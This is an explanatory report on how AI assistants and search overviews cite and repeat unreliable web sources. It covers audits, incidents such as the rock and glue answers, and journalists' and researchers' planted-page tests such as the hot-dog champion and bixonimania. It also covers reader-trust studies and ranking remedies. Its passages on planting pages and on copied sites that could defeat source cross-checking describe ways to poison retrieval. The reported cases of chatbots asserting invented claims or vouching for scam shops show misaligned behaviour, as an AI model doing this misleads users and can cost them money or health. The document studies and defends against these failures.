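AI assistants' answers about the news have serious sourcing problems more often than major accuracy problems. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, affected 31%, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. At least 25% of the answers therefore had a significant problem but no major accuracy problem. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. The answers date from the first half of 2025, so newer versions may do better.

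Forum AI's *NewsBench* study, described earlier, produced an even higher figure. Four chatbots' answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). An answer fails if it has a problem in any one of these areas. Anchor Change, a newsletter by one of Forum AI's experts, lists a clear partisan lean and a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet among the problems that count as failures.

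The 90% is therefore not a rate of false answers. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so at least 54% of them failed only on bias or sources. Combining several tests in this way quickly produces a high total. If 36% of answers failed on accuracy, 55% on bias and 65% on sources, for example, and the failures were independent, the combined rate would be

$$1 - (0.64 \times 0.45 \times 0.35) \approx 90\%.$$

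The last two percentages are invented, but they show that no single problem has to be nearly universal. The separate rates are more useful than the total because the three problems differ in how much they matter and how easily experts can agree on them. For example, a wrong voting deadline is harmful, but one link to a state outlet for an official's exact words may not be.

Voters may also miss the best source even when everything in an answer is reliable. States United Democracy Center, a US nonprofit, examined nearly 1,000 AI answers about elections from autumn 2025 and the following winter. The AI platforms directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. A local newspaper might be a credible source for the same information, but the official site is the one officials update when a polling place moves.

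Partisan sites that imitate local newspapers are harder for these measures to detect. In October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) described a test in which NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive US House races. ChatGPT cited a network of such sites in 19 answers, or about half, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). Because the test had only about 40 answers, the true rate could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower.

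One question in the test was which candidates in a Michigan district "care about affordability". ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, praised his affordability plan as the most detailed, and linked to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. The *Beacon* presents itself as a local news site, but all 16 of its stories are about McCann. It is one of ten sites in the test that each promote a single Democrat. The ten belong to a group of 37 that a security firm had identified. NPR couldn't find out who runs them.

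Every sentence in the *Beacon* could be true, so a check for false claims might find nothing wrong. ChatGPT's answer might also be fully grounded, because the site does describe McCann's plan in detail. A new site like this may be unrated, and credibility rates exclude unrated sites. The harm comes from treating a campaign's publicity as independent reporting. Few other pages compare local candidates on affordability, so a site written to answer such questions has little competition.

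Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites. The same pages were available to both companies, so ChatGPT's problem probably lies in how its search selects or ranks pages. Google's results also show that better filtering is possible, at least for this network.

### Cited pages and influential pages

These studies count the links that a user can see, but the linked pages did not necessarily produce the answer. In December 2025, hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, an AI Overview stated that Paul had won. It cited several sources, but Grossman and colleagues found that only one, a Facebook post by a satirical sports account, contained that claim. Counting citations would give all of the sources equal weight, although most of them can't have supplied the false result.

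A system can also cite a page that had no influence on the answer. A model may write a sentence from what it learned in training, and the system may then attach a page on the same subject. Sometimes a page also shapes an answer without appearing among the links. Webb acknowledges that Oumi couldn't see which text Google gave to Gemini, which may have included other parts of the cited pages or sources that Google never showed to the user. *SourceBench* likewise counted only the links in a model's final answer and ignored other pages the model visited along the way.

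The test suggested earlier for the Pravda network, removing its pages and asking again, also works for a single page. The influence of a page $s$ on a claim is

$$P(\text{claim} \mid \text{all retrieved pages}) - P(\text{claim} \mid \text{all retrieved pages except } s).$$

If an AI system reports 40 deaths in the Tarn Mill fire in 90% of runs with the ghost-tour page and 10% of runs without it, the page's influence is 80 percentage points. If the system reports the same death toll when the page is removed, it didn't need the page for that figure, even if its answer cites it.

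This test needs many runs because the answers vary. It can also miss the influence of pages that repeat each other. If a travel blog has copied the false number from the ghost-tour company, removing either page leaves the other, so neither seems to have any influence. The number disappears only when the researcher removes both.

People outside Google or OpenAI can't remove pages from those companies' search results, but they can publish new ones. If a researcher puts an invented claim on a single page and a chatbot repeats it a few days later, the claim almost certainly came from that page.

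## Incidents and field tests traced to a single source

A false answer is easiest to trace when it is so odd that only one page could have supplied it. Some of these pages are old jokes, and others are tests that journalists and researchers published.

One traced answer is enough to prove that a single bad page can reach users through an AI system. It doesn't show how often this happens, partly because people mostly report the attempts that work. If a planted page had only a 10% chance of success and 20 people each tried once, the chance of at least one success would be

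$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%,$$

and the person who succeeded would probably be the one to write about it.

### Rocks and glue

In May 2024, soon after Google launched AI Overviews across the US, the feature advised people to eat "at least one small rock" a day. The wording came almost directly from a 2021 headline in The Onion, a satirical newspaper, as The A.V. Club's *Google’s AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion* points out. But the AI Overview cited the website of ResFrac, a geological software company, whose post *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021) reproduces the start of the article. The company posted it because the article's photo showed one of its advisers.

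A check on the website's reputation would probably have missed that the article was copied from The Onion. A company of geologists and engineers is a plausible authority on rocks, and a blocklist containing The Onion's own address would not have blocked the copy. The text was a much better indication of the problem, since it recommends hiding rocks in ice cream and describes people going to hospital after trying to eat boulders.

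Google's blog post about the errors, *AI Overviews*, attributes the answer about eating rocks to a data void. Practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat, and the AI Overview "faithfully linked" to one of the only pages on the subject. According to the post, Google built the feature to show only information that top web results back up, and the answer about rocks met that goal of groundedness.

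In the other famous error, someone asked how to stop cheese sliding off a pizza, and an AI Overview suggested adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce. A data void doesn't explain this error as well, because cooks do have this problem and good advice about it is easy to find. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced the suggestion to an 11-year-old Reddit comment. The commenter also promised "a little unique flavor", according to The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post*. The comment may have ranked well simply because it answered the question directly. 404 Media connects the error to the $60 million a year that Google pays for Reddit's data, but the comment was on the public web, so Google's search could have found it without the deal.

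Google made more than a dozen changes to AI Overviews. It limited the use of satire and of user posts that could contain misleading advice, and tried to stop the overviews from appearing for nonsensical questions. It also reported content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. Those policies cover harmful or obscene content, so the figure does not measure how often the overviews were wrong.

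AI Overviews may also have become much rarer. Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, cites research by the marketing firm BrightEdge in which the share of searches with an AI Overview fell from 84% to 15%. Google disputed these figures. A cut of that size would remove about four-fifths of the errors even if the system got no better at judging sources.

In June, a developer found that the search "how much glue to add to pizza" again produced an AI Overview with the same advice, this time citing a Business Insider article about the original mistake. The Verge, a technology news site, got the same result, but about a day later 9to5Google could no longer get an AI Overview for that search. The search was worded as if glue belongs on pizza, much like the leading questions in NewsGuard's audits. The article had repeated the advice only to report that it was wrong, but the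 system left out that context. Journalists who cover such errors therefore create new pages that a system can copy the errors from.

Satire continued to cause errors after Google's changes, as the answers about microscopic bees and the Jake Paul fight show. Google also warned in 2024 that many of the circulating screenshots were fake, including one about smoking while pregnant. It confirmed that the answers about rocks and glue were real, so they are better evidence than most viral examples.

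### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain deliberately planted a false claim on his personal website, in an article naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. He made up the contest, the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, and listed some invented rivals alongside real reporters who had agreed to take part.

Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) describes a web page that took 20 minutes to write and falsely called its writer a hot dog eating champion. Within a day, Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not. A developer could hardly have trained and released a new model in that time, so the systems almost certainly found the page by searching the web.

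This was easy because the subject was obscure. Google's data showed almost no searches for it, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, and no accurate page contradicted Germain's. The same trick would probably fail for a claim about who won the last World Cup.

Claude may have found the page and distrusted it, or it may never have found it. Both look equally careful, but a system that fails to find a false page would miss a true one too. For *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, invented a brand and published conflicting material about it. ChatGPT (including GPT-5, a 2025 model) mostly relied on the brand's official FAQ, while Copilot mixed in false details from elsewhere. Claude kept replying that the brand did not exist, apparently because it couldn't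 see any of the pages.

In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain said that Google and OpenAI had told him they knew about the problem and were working on it, but they had not solved it by then. He had also published an article about traffic police who were supposedly brilliant at hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for the subject during their conversation, an AI Overview cited his website and praised a nonexistent "Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland".

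Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take Germain's title with an article that falsely claimed she had won a later contest in Paris. The AI system she was trying to fool still named Germain as champion. Germain suspects that his own BBC story and several blog posts had strengthened his claim by repeating it, even though the BBC story made clear that it was false. This would fit what happened with the glue, but one failed attempt can't confirm his explanation.

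Companies have a stronger motive than journalists to publish pages like these. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best product of some kind, cited a company's own list ranking that company first in roughly 44% of cases. This suggests that many recommendations rest on advertising, though the figure does not measure how many answers were false. He also found health answers that drew on a company's fake study of its own medical product.

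### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to show her students how information enters language models. The disease supposedly affected people who spend too long in front of screens. Smithsonian Magazine reports that her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) in early 2024. She confirms the main facts in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

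The preprints contained several clues that they were fake. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", and the team wrote in the methods section that the whole paper was made up and thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise in the acknowledgements. Futurism reported that Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity nevertheless treated the disease as real. The disease's name had not existed before, so the claim must ultimately have come from the team's texts.

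The systems may never have seen most of the clues, because a retrieved passage about symptoms would look normal without the acknowledgements. The scientific paper format probably helped too, as it did in the tests of research agents described earlier.

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around training data, particularly Common Crawl, but her results don't show that the models learned about the disease in training. She noticed "immediately" that they had picked up the blog posts and preprints, which seems more consistent with web search. Copilot and Perplexity both search the web before they answer.

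The risk to ordinary patients was also smaller than headlines about the case might suggest. When she described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested common problems such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue light. Someone who asked about the disease by name would have been more likely to get a false answer, but few people had reason to know it.

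Three researchers in India then cited the preprints as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal that later retracted their paper, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made the disease more credible to language models. A model that found both the paper and the preprints would seem to have two sources, one of them peer-reviewed, although the paper only repeated the preprints.

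The preprint server has removed both preprints, but the false answers continued for about two years after the original test. In 2026, ChatGPT told *Nature* that the condition was probably made up, then described it as real a few days later. OpenAI replied that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information. That may be true on average, but a patient who asks only once could still get the false answer.

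Her team consulted doctors and patients beforehand to limit the harm. Even so, the case shows that inventing a subject doesn't make a test document completely safe. Many people have sore eyes and may need information about them, whereas nobody needs facts about an imaginary agency.

### Shops that may be fake

In September 2026, the company Podqi tested a more common question, where to buy something. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, including Lululemon and Birkenstock, and collected 6,795 answers in two rounds. The questions covered online shops, other sellers and regional websites.

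Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that about 9% of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity contained a risky site. The rate was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper, so about 5% of all answers recommended a risky site.

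Most of the warnings came from ChatGPT, which gave one in 24% of its risky answers. If each chatbot supplied a third of the total, the other two warned shoppers in only about 3% of theirs:

$$\frac{0.09 \times (15 + 8 + 4) - 0.24 \times 8}{15 + 4} \approx 3\%.$$

Podqi has a commercial interest in these results, because brands that worry about chatbots are more likely to become its customers. It sells software that finds counterfeits and sites that impersonate brands, and helps the brands' lawyers act against them, according to Comcast's *Inside the AI Engine Taking on the Global Infringement Explosion*. Axios (2025) reported that Podqi raised $3.2 million from investors that year.

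The numbers may still be right, but Podqi also decided what counted as risky, and its broad definition includes impersonators, abandoned web addresses and sellers of suspected counterfeits. Nobody can lose money through an abandoned address until a scammer buys it. A shop that openly sells cheap copies harms the brand, but some of its customers may know what they are buying. The share of answers that could have led someone to lose money that day was therefore probably below 9%.

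The false answers also had more than one cause. Questions about regional shops and international delivery produced risky sites 16% of the time. For brands that had no regional shops, chatbots sometimes made them up without repeating a bad source. Perplexity also presented an unrelated site as the official shop of the fashion brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were genuine. It may have copied this guarantee from the site, since a fake shop would claim to be genuine, but the answer alone doesn't show whether it did.

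Risky links appeared about twice as often for smaller brands as for well-known ones, perhaps because fewer reliable pages identify a small brand's real website. Something similar may have happened earlier in 2026, when ChatGPT recommended copies of the shop of Russell & Bromley, a shoe retailer. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* reports that scammers set up the copies after the retailer disappeared as an independent business. The copies had less competition because the real shop was gone.

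The share of answers that included a risky site fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second, too large a change within a month to treat 9% as a stable rate. Podqi also prepared its questions in advance, and its test did not measure how many real shoppers followed a bad link or lost money. Google and OpenAI said they were continuing to improve accuracy and protection against deceptive sites, while Perplexity cited its good results in independent tests and accepted that no system is perfectly accurate. In *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026), Podqi's chief executive advises people to check a shop's address before entering card details.

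### A false answer without a false source

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews. The overviews had accused two publishing companies of running subscription traps and often changing names, among other things, according to the official text of the judgment (LG München I, 2026). Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the cited pages did not contain the accusations. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the system had confused the publishers with other, dubious companies. Every page it used could have been accurate, so better sources might not have prevented the error.

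According to an English version of the judgment from PPC Land (2026), Google told the publishers that it couldn't process their first complaint and referred them to an online form. After they used the form, Google asked for more information. Meanwhile, the AI Overviews had changed, either by themselves or because Google corrected them, and now included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The court still issued an interim injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google plans to appeal.

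The ruling leaves open what would happen if an AI Overview accurately repeated a defamatory page. According to PPC Land, the court treated AI Overviews differently from search results for three reasons: they use their own wording, they contain claims found in no source, and victims would otherwise have no legal remedy. The first reason would still apply to a repeated falsehood, but the second would not. The third would be weaker because the victim could usually sue whoever published the page.

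## Studies of how readers use and trust cited answers

A false answer does harm only if someone sees it and believes it. Researchers mostly study these two steps separately. They know much more about how many people see AI answers and open the links than about what those people believe afterward.

### How many people see AI answers

The Reuters Institute (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its report on digital news. According to the report's chapter on chatbots, 10% use chatbots for news every week, but only 1% call AI their main source of news. Just 20% trust news from chatbots. The figure is 44% among chatbot users and 17% among everyone else, so the people most likely to see a false answer are also the most likely to trust it. A third of those who get news from chatbots ask them how reliable a news source is.

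Estimates of how many people use chatbots for political information depend heavily on the question asked. *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,954 Americans by the Weidenbaum Center at Washington University in St. Louis in October 2025. About two in ten had got political information from a chatbot in the past week, and 12% trusted chatbots for it at least most of the time. But only a third of these users, or about 7% of everyone surveyed, had gone to a chatbot to find out about politics. The rest presumably came across the information while doing something else. The 7% figure is close to the result of a 2026 poll in Anchor Change, in which 9% of US voters said they had ever used AI to learn about politics or decide how to vote. In Britain, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*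 (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) found that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the week before the 2024 election.

Many more people see AI answers without asking for them. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers 900 US adults who let researchers record their browsing in March 2025. That month, 58% of them ran at least one Google search that produced an AI summary, and 18% of their searches produced one. By early 2026, AI Overviews appeared for about 42% of searches in an experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. Participants in that experiment had to be active web users, which may explain part of the difference.

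Health questions are especially likely to produce an AI answer. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran 11,372 real search queries in seven countries in late 2024. AI Overviews appeared for 51% of the searches about health and 5% of those about shopping. They appeared for only 1% of searches that mentioned Covid, perhaps because Google was restricting the feature on that subject.

### How often people open the links

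In the Pew Research Center data, people clicked a link in an AI summary on 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits and on 15% of visits to pages without a summary. Pew repeated the searches in April to determine which had summaries, and counted only the first three links in each. The 1% may therefore be slightly too low, but even a figure several times higher would be tiny.

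Summaries might not cause the gap between 8% and 15%, because the questions that trigger them may need fewer clicks anyway. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same data and found that the gap remained after controlling for query length and form and for differences between users. The analysis could not rule out other differences, such as the subject of the search.

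Agarwal and Sen ran a randomised experiment in which US participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 people, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. In both groups, over 95% noticed no change or weren't sure.

| | AI Overviews visible | AI Overviews hidden |
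|---|---|---|
| **Searches that trigger an AI Overview** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without such a click | 72% | 54% |
| **Other searches** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches without such a click | 50% | 47% |

AI Overviews thus cut clicks by 38% where they appeared. The two groups barely differed on other searches, which is consistent with AI Overviews causing the drop. In a later ProMarket article, the researchers put the cut at 39.8%. All participants used Chrome on desktop computers, so the effect may differ on phones. The extension sent a third group to Google's conversational AI Mode. This group clicked even less, but so many of its members dropped out that the comparison is unreliable.

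Fewer clicks don't necessarily mean less checking, because people usually click on a search result to find an answer rather than to verify one. The 1% figure also includes searches where an error would hardly matter. But people may not check much even when their task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students opened ChatGPT's references most often, but still only about 12% of the time. The study was very small, and the students could probably judge some of the answers from memory, such as why leaves change colour in autumn.

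People report checking much more often than this. Across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Since 9% use chatbots for news, this is nearly half of those users. They may be more careful than the average person using Google, and they were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they click to verify the news. But the institute warns that people misremember what they do and tend to give answers that make them look good.

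Opening a link also exposes an unsupported claim more easily than an unreliable source. In the Tarn Mill example, a reader who opened the archive's page would see that the figure of 21 deaths isn't there. A reader who opened the ghost-tour page would find the figure of 40 and would have to notice that the source is weak.

### Whether references raise trust

Li and Aral tested how references affect readers' trust by showing the same answers with and without them. In March and April 2024, they showed 4,927 US adults Google AI search answers to nine questions, such as whether more gun control would reduce crime. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score.

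Adding references raised trust by 0.09 points, a small effect on a seven-point scale. When the researchers replaced one reference in some of the answers with a broken or irrelevant link, trust fell by 0.02 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. They conclude that references create trust even when the references are wrong.

The evidence for this is much better for broken links than for irrelevant ones. With a broken link, the 95% confidence interval for the change in trust is

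$$-0.021 \pm 1.96 \times 0.017 \approx -0.05 \text{ to } +0.01,$$

so any loss was probably smaller than the gain from having references. Only two questions had an irrelevant link, and there the interval runs from about −0.14 to +0.12. An irrelevant link could therefore have cancelled the whole gain without the experiment detecting it.

The simplest explanation for the result is that few participants opened the links. A broken link looks like a working one until someone clicks it, and participants who saw references made only about one extra click for every three answers. They did respond to problems they could see. Highlighting doubtful passages in orange, sometimes with well-supported ones in green, lowered trust by 0.16 points.

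The paper's other main finding, that people trust AI answers less than ordinary search, has weaker support. Participants who saw the same text labelled as an ordinary search result trusted it 0.04 points more than those who saw it labelled as an AI answer. That difference was not significant in a test that randomly reshuffled participants between groups (p = 0.27), while the effect of references was significant (p = 0.03).

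These results don't show how people react to a false answer with references, because the researchers changed only the links, not the text. Two of the nine answers did contain mistakes. One, about policies against inflation, included measures for fighting deflation. But the researchers left both answers out of the comparison between good and bad links because even the original references didn't support them.

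### What people believe after a wrong answer

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested false answers directly, though without citations or web search. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. They came to trust the chatbot 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

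The 48% is probably too high for someone reading an ordinary cited answer. The researchers chose hard questions with two options each, of which other students had answered only 47% correctly. They also told the 123 participants in the first experiment not to look anything up. A chatbot told to win an argument is presumably also more persuasive than one summarising an unreliable page. The result about feedback seems more likely to apply to ordinary cited answers. Someone who reads a false claim about a distant war may never find out that it was false, and so would have no reason to trust the chatbot less next time.

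### Comparisons with ordinary search

Comparisons of what people learn from chatbots and from search engines are more reassuring. Luettgau and colleagues ran randomised trials with 2,858 people in total, in which some researched political issues with a chatbot and others searched the internet themselves. Both methods increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones to the same extent. The UK AI Security Institute, where most of the researchers worked, reports that this held for all four issues and even when the chatbots were instructed to be more persuasive.

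Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found much the same in two US experiments, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help, and about as much as people who used Google. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) reports that personalised chatbot replies moved people's beliefs 0.35 points towards the truth, compared with 0.10 in a control group. The experiment did not compare the chatbot with a search engine.

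These trials are good evidence against the idea that chatbots generally leave people worse informed. They are weaker evidence about the effect of unreliable sources, because reliable material on crime rates or vaccine safety is easy to find. A trial on obscure or newly invented stories, where weak sources dominate, could have a different result. People can also become better informed on average even if a minority get a false answer and believe it.

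Users' impressions are a poor substitute for testing what they know. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people with and without AI Overviews rated Google's information quality nearly the same, but they might well not have noticed if the AI Overviews had made them slightly better or worse informed.

### From a wrong answer to a lasting false belief

Audits find many false answers, while trials find that people learn from chatbots. Both can be right. Suppose that 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a false story that 30% of them already believe. The chatbot fails a quarter of the time, roughly as in NPR's comparison with search engines. A false answer raises the share who believe the story to 50%, a correct one lowers it to 15%, and 60% of these changes last for a month. Then the chatbot's effects after a month are

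$$\text{false beliefs added} = 1{,}000 \times 0.25 \times (0.50 - 0.30) \times 0.6 = 30,$$

$$\text{false beliefs removed} = 1{,}000 \times 0.75 \times (0.30 - 0.15) \times 0.6 \approx 68.$$

The group ends up better informed, although 250 people got a false answer. With these numbers, the chatbot would do more harm than good only if it failed more than 43% of the time. But if the story is so new that nobody believes it yet, there are no false beliefs for correct answers to remove, so the chatbot can only add them.

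All of these figures except the failure rate are invented, because nobody has measured them for false answers that cite real pages. A study would have to record what people believed, show them such answers, and ask again weeks later. It would also need a comparison group, since some people would have picked up the false story from a search engine or a friend anyway.

Li and Aral write that only search companies can test designs on real users. Agarwal and Sen's extension shows that outsiders can run some of these tests too, but false answers of this kind are probably too rare to study in an experiment of that size. Their two main groups made about 70,000 searches. If one search in 1,000 concerned a false story, AI Overviews appeared for 42% of those searches, and a quarter of the overviews were wrong, the experiment would contain about seven false answers.

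Google and OpenAI have enough users to fill this gap. For a list of debunked claims, they could publish how many people asked about each one, how many got a false answer, and how many of those opened a cited page or asked a follow-up question. These totals need not reveal what any individual asked. Logs don't record what people believe, so the companies would also have to survey some of their users. It would be wrong to leave a known false answer in place for an experiment, but a company could compare people who asked shortly before it corrected an answer with people who asked shortly after.

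## Tests of ways to reduce reliance on unreliable sources

Researchers have tested remedies at nearly every step from the search to the answer the reader sees. The results depend heavily on whether researchers tell the system which sources to trust or leave it to judge for itself, as it would have to on the open web.

### Ranking pages by reliability

The simplest remedy changes the ranking formula. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the query by a reliability weight:

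$$\text{score}(q, d) = \text{sim}(q, d) \times \lambda(s_d).$$

Here $s_d$ is the source type of document $d$. The weights, set by hand, are 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for governments, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

Suppose the ghost-tour page about the Tarn Mill fire has a similarity score of 0.80 and the county archive's page has 0.55. The ghost-tour page ranks first on similarity alone. If the system treats the ghost-tour page as a blog and the archive's page as a government source, the scores become 0.40 and 0.50, and the archive's page ranks first.

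The researchers tested the formula on 120 health documents they had compiled, including ten planted documents with false or misleading medical claims. Across ten questions, the share of relevant documents in the top five results rose from 48% to 72%. But the share of planted documents fell only from 32% to 28%, or from 16 to 14 of the 50 results. The top five for every question still included at least one planted document, and for two questions they included more than before. This may be because the weights also push down sound documents with poor labels. A false user post, at 0.40, can outrank an accurate page of unknown origin, at 0.35.

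The test was also easier than the web, because the planted documents were accurately labeled as user posts or AI-generated text. When the researchers gave false documents the labels of more reliable sources, the formula was less effective at keeping them out. If the ghost-tour company passed itself off as an established newspaper, its score would be 0.60 and it would rank first again.

On real web pages, ranking by credibility mostly made answers worse. Ge, Wu and colleagues, in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, a 2025 conference paper, searched Google for 3,180 fact-checked claims in September 2024 and archived the top ten results. They kept 611 claims for which GPT-4 found pages on both sides, and asked three open-weight models whether each claim was true. Their ranking formula adds credibility instead of multiplying by it:

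$$s = s_{\text{relevance}} + \beta\, s_{\text{credibility}}.$$

Researchers tested two versions of the credibility score, each obtained in two ways, on the full set and on a smaller set of conflicts that people had confirmed. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 24 comparisons with ordinary ranking, by up to 4.5 percentage points. The researchers suggest that the most credible sites often lack the most useful evidence. For example, a loosely related article from a famous newspaper can displace the only page that discusses the claim.

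Removing low-credibility sites before ranking, based on expert ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, changed accuracy by less than one point. One likely reason is that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged only 30% of the misleading sources as unreliable. A filter based on site ratings can't remove a misleading page from a site that has a good rating or no rating.

### Cross-checking sources against each other

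A system that has no ratings for its sources can try to estimate their reliability from how often they agree. RA-RAG, a method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024), does this before any user asks a question. It needs a set of check questions but not their answers.

1. Give every source the same weight.
2. Have a language model answer each check question separately from each source's documents, or reply "I don't know". Choose the answer with the largest total weight.
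3. Score each source by the share of its answers that match the chosen ones, leaving out the "I don't know" replies.
4. Turn the scores into new weights, and repeat from step 2 until the weights settle.

If $w_i$ is the score of source $i$ and there are $N$ sources, the new weight is

$$v_i = N w_i - 1.$$

A source gets a weight of zero if it agrees with the chosen answer only one time in $N$, about as often as guessing among $N$ possible answers would. Sources that agree less often get a negative weight.

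When a user asks a question, RA-RAG goes down the list from the most reliable source until four sources have given an answer, then takes a weighted vote. In one example, the question was when a season of the television series *Shameless* began. Of six sources, three gave no answer, two with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 gave November 2018, and one with 0.89 gave November 2017. A simple majority vote picks 2018. By the formula, the weights for 2018 are 0.56 and 0.92, a total of 1.48, and the weight for 2017 is 4.34, so the weighted vote picks 2017, which is correct.

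For the main experiments, the researchers simulated the sources. Good ones were right 90% of the time and bad ones 10%, and each covered 60% of the questions. A language model wrote the false documents and paraphrased true ones from Wikipedia. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, on one set of questions with nine sources:

| Bad sources out of nine | Ordinary retrieval | Simple majority | RA-RAG | Vote with known reliabilities |
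|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 74% | 74% | 75% |
| 4 | 46% | 63% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 41% | 56% | 67% | 67% |
| 7 | 29% | 33% | 56% | 56% |

RA-RAG did about as well as a vote in which the researchers supplied the true reliabilities, even when seven of the nine sources were bad. It seems surprising that two good sources could prevail over seven bad ones. They could because the bad sources made their errors independently, each picking one of nine wrong answers at random. When two good sources both answer a question, they agree about 81% of the time. Two bad ones agree only

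$$0.1^2 + \frac{0.9^2}{9} = 10\%$$

of the time, so the good sources stand out as the ones that confirm each other.

Propaganda sites that copy one another don't behave like this. If all the bad sources gave the same wrong answer to each question, two of them would agree $0.1^2 + 0.9^2 = 82\%$ of the time. Seven such sources would outvote the two good ones in the first round, and RA-RAG would then rate the copies as reliable. Like the log-odds calculation for a careful reader, the method needs information about which sources are independent. Training a model to ignore repeated text, as Schuster and colleagues did, wouldn't solve this, because RA-RAG counts the votes outside the model. A designer could treat sites with nearly identical text as a single source, though paraphrased copies would be harder to detect.

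Hwang and colleagues also tested the reliability estimates on real material. They checked two politicians' claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated, along with posts from a news account on X, against Google News results.

| Source | True share of claims | RA-RAG's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 17% | 18% |
| Politician B | 61% | 54% |
| News account on X | 74% | 66% |

These estimates are close, but there are only three, and this test didn't measure whether the weights improved answers to users' questions. Fact-checkers and journalists had also written a lot about the politicians' claims. For the news account, whose posts were recent, the method judged only 80% of individual claims correctly, compared with 93 to 95% for the politicians. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method would work poorly on specialised subjects, which have few sources to compare.

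### Scoring single facts

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, score facts instead of sources. Their system breaks each document into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Donald Duck, creation year, 1934". A language model gives each statement a credibility score, and the system ranks statements by

$$R = \alpha \cdot \text{relevance} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{credibility}.$$

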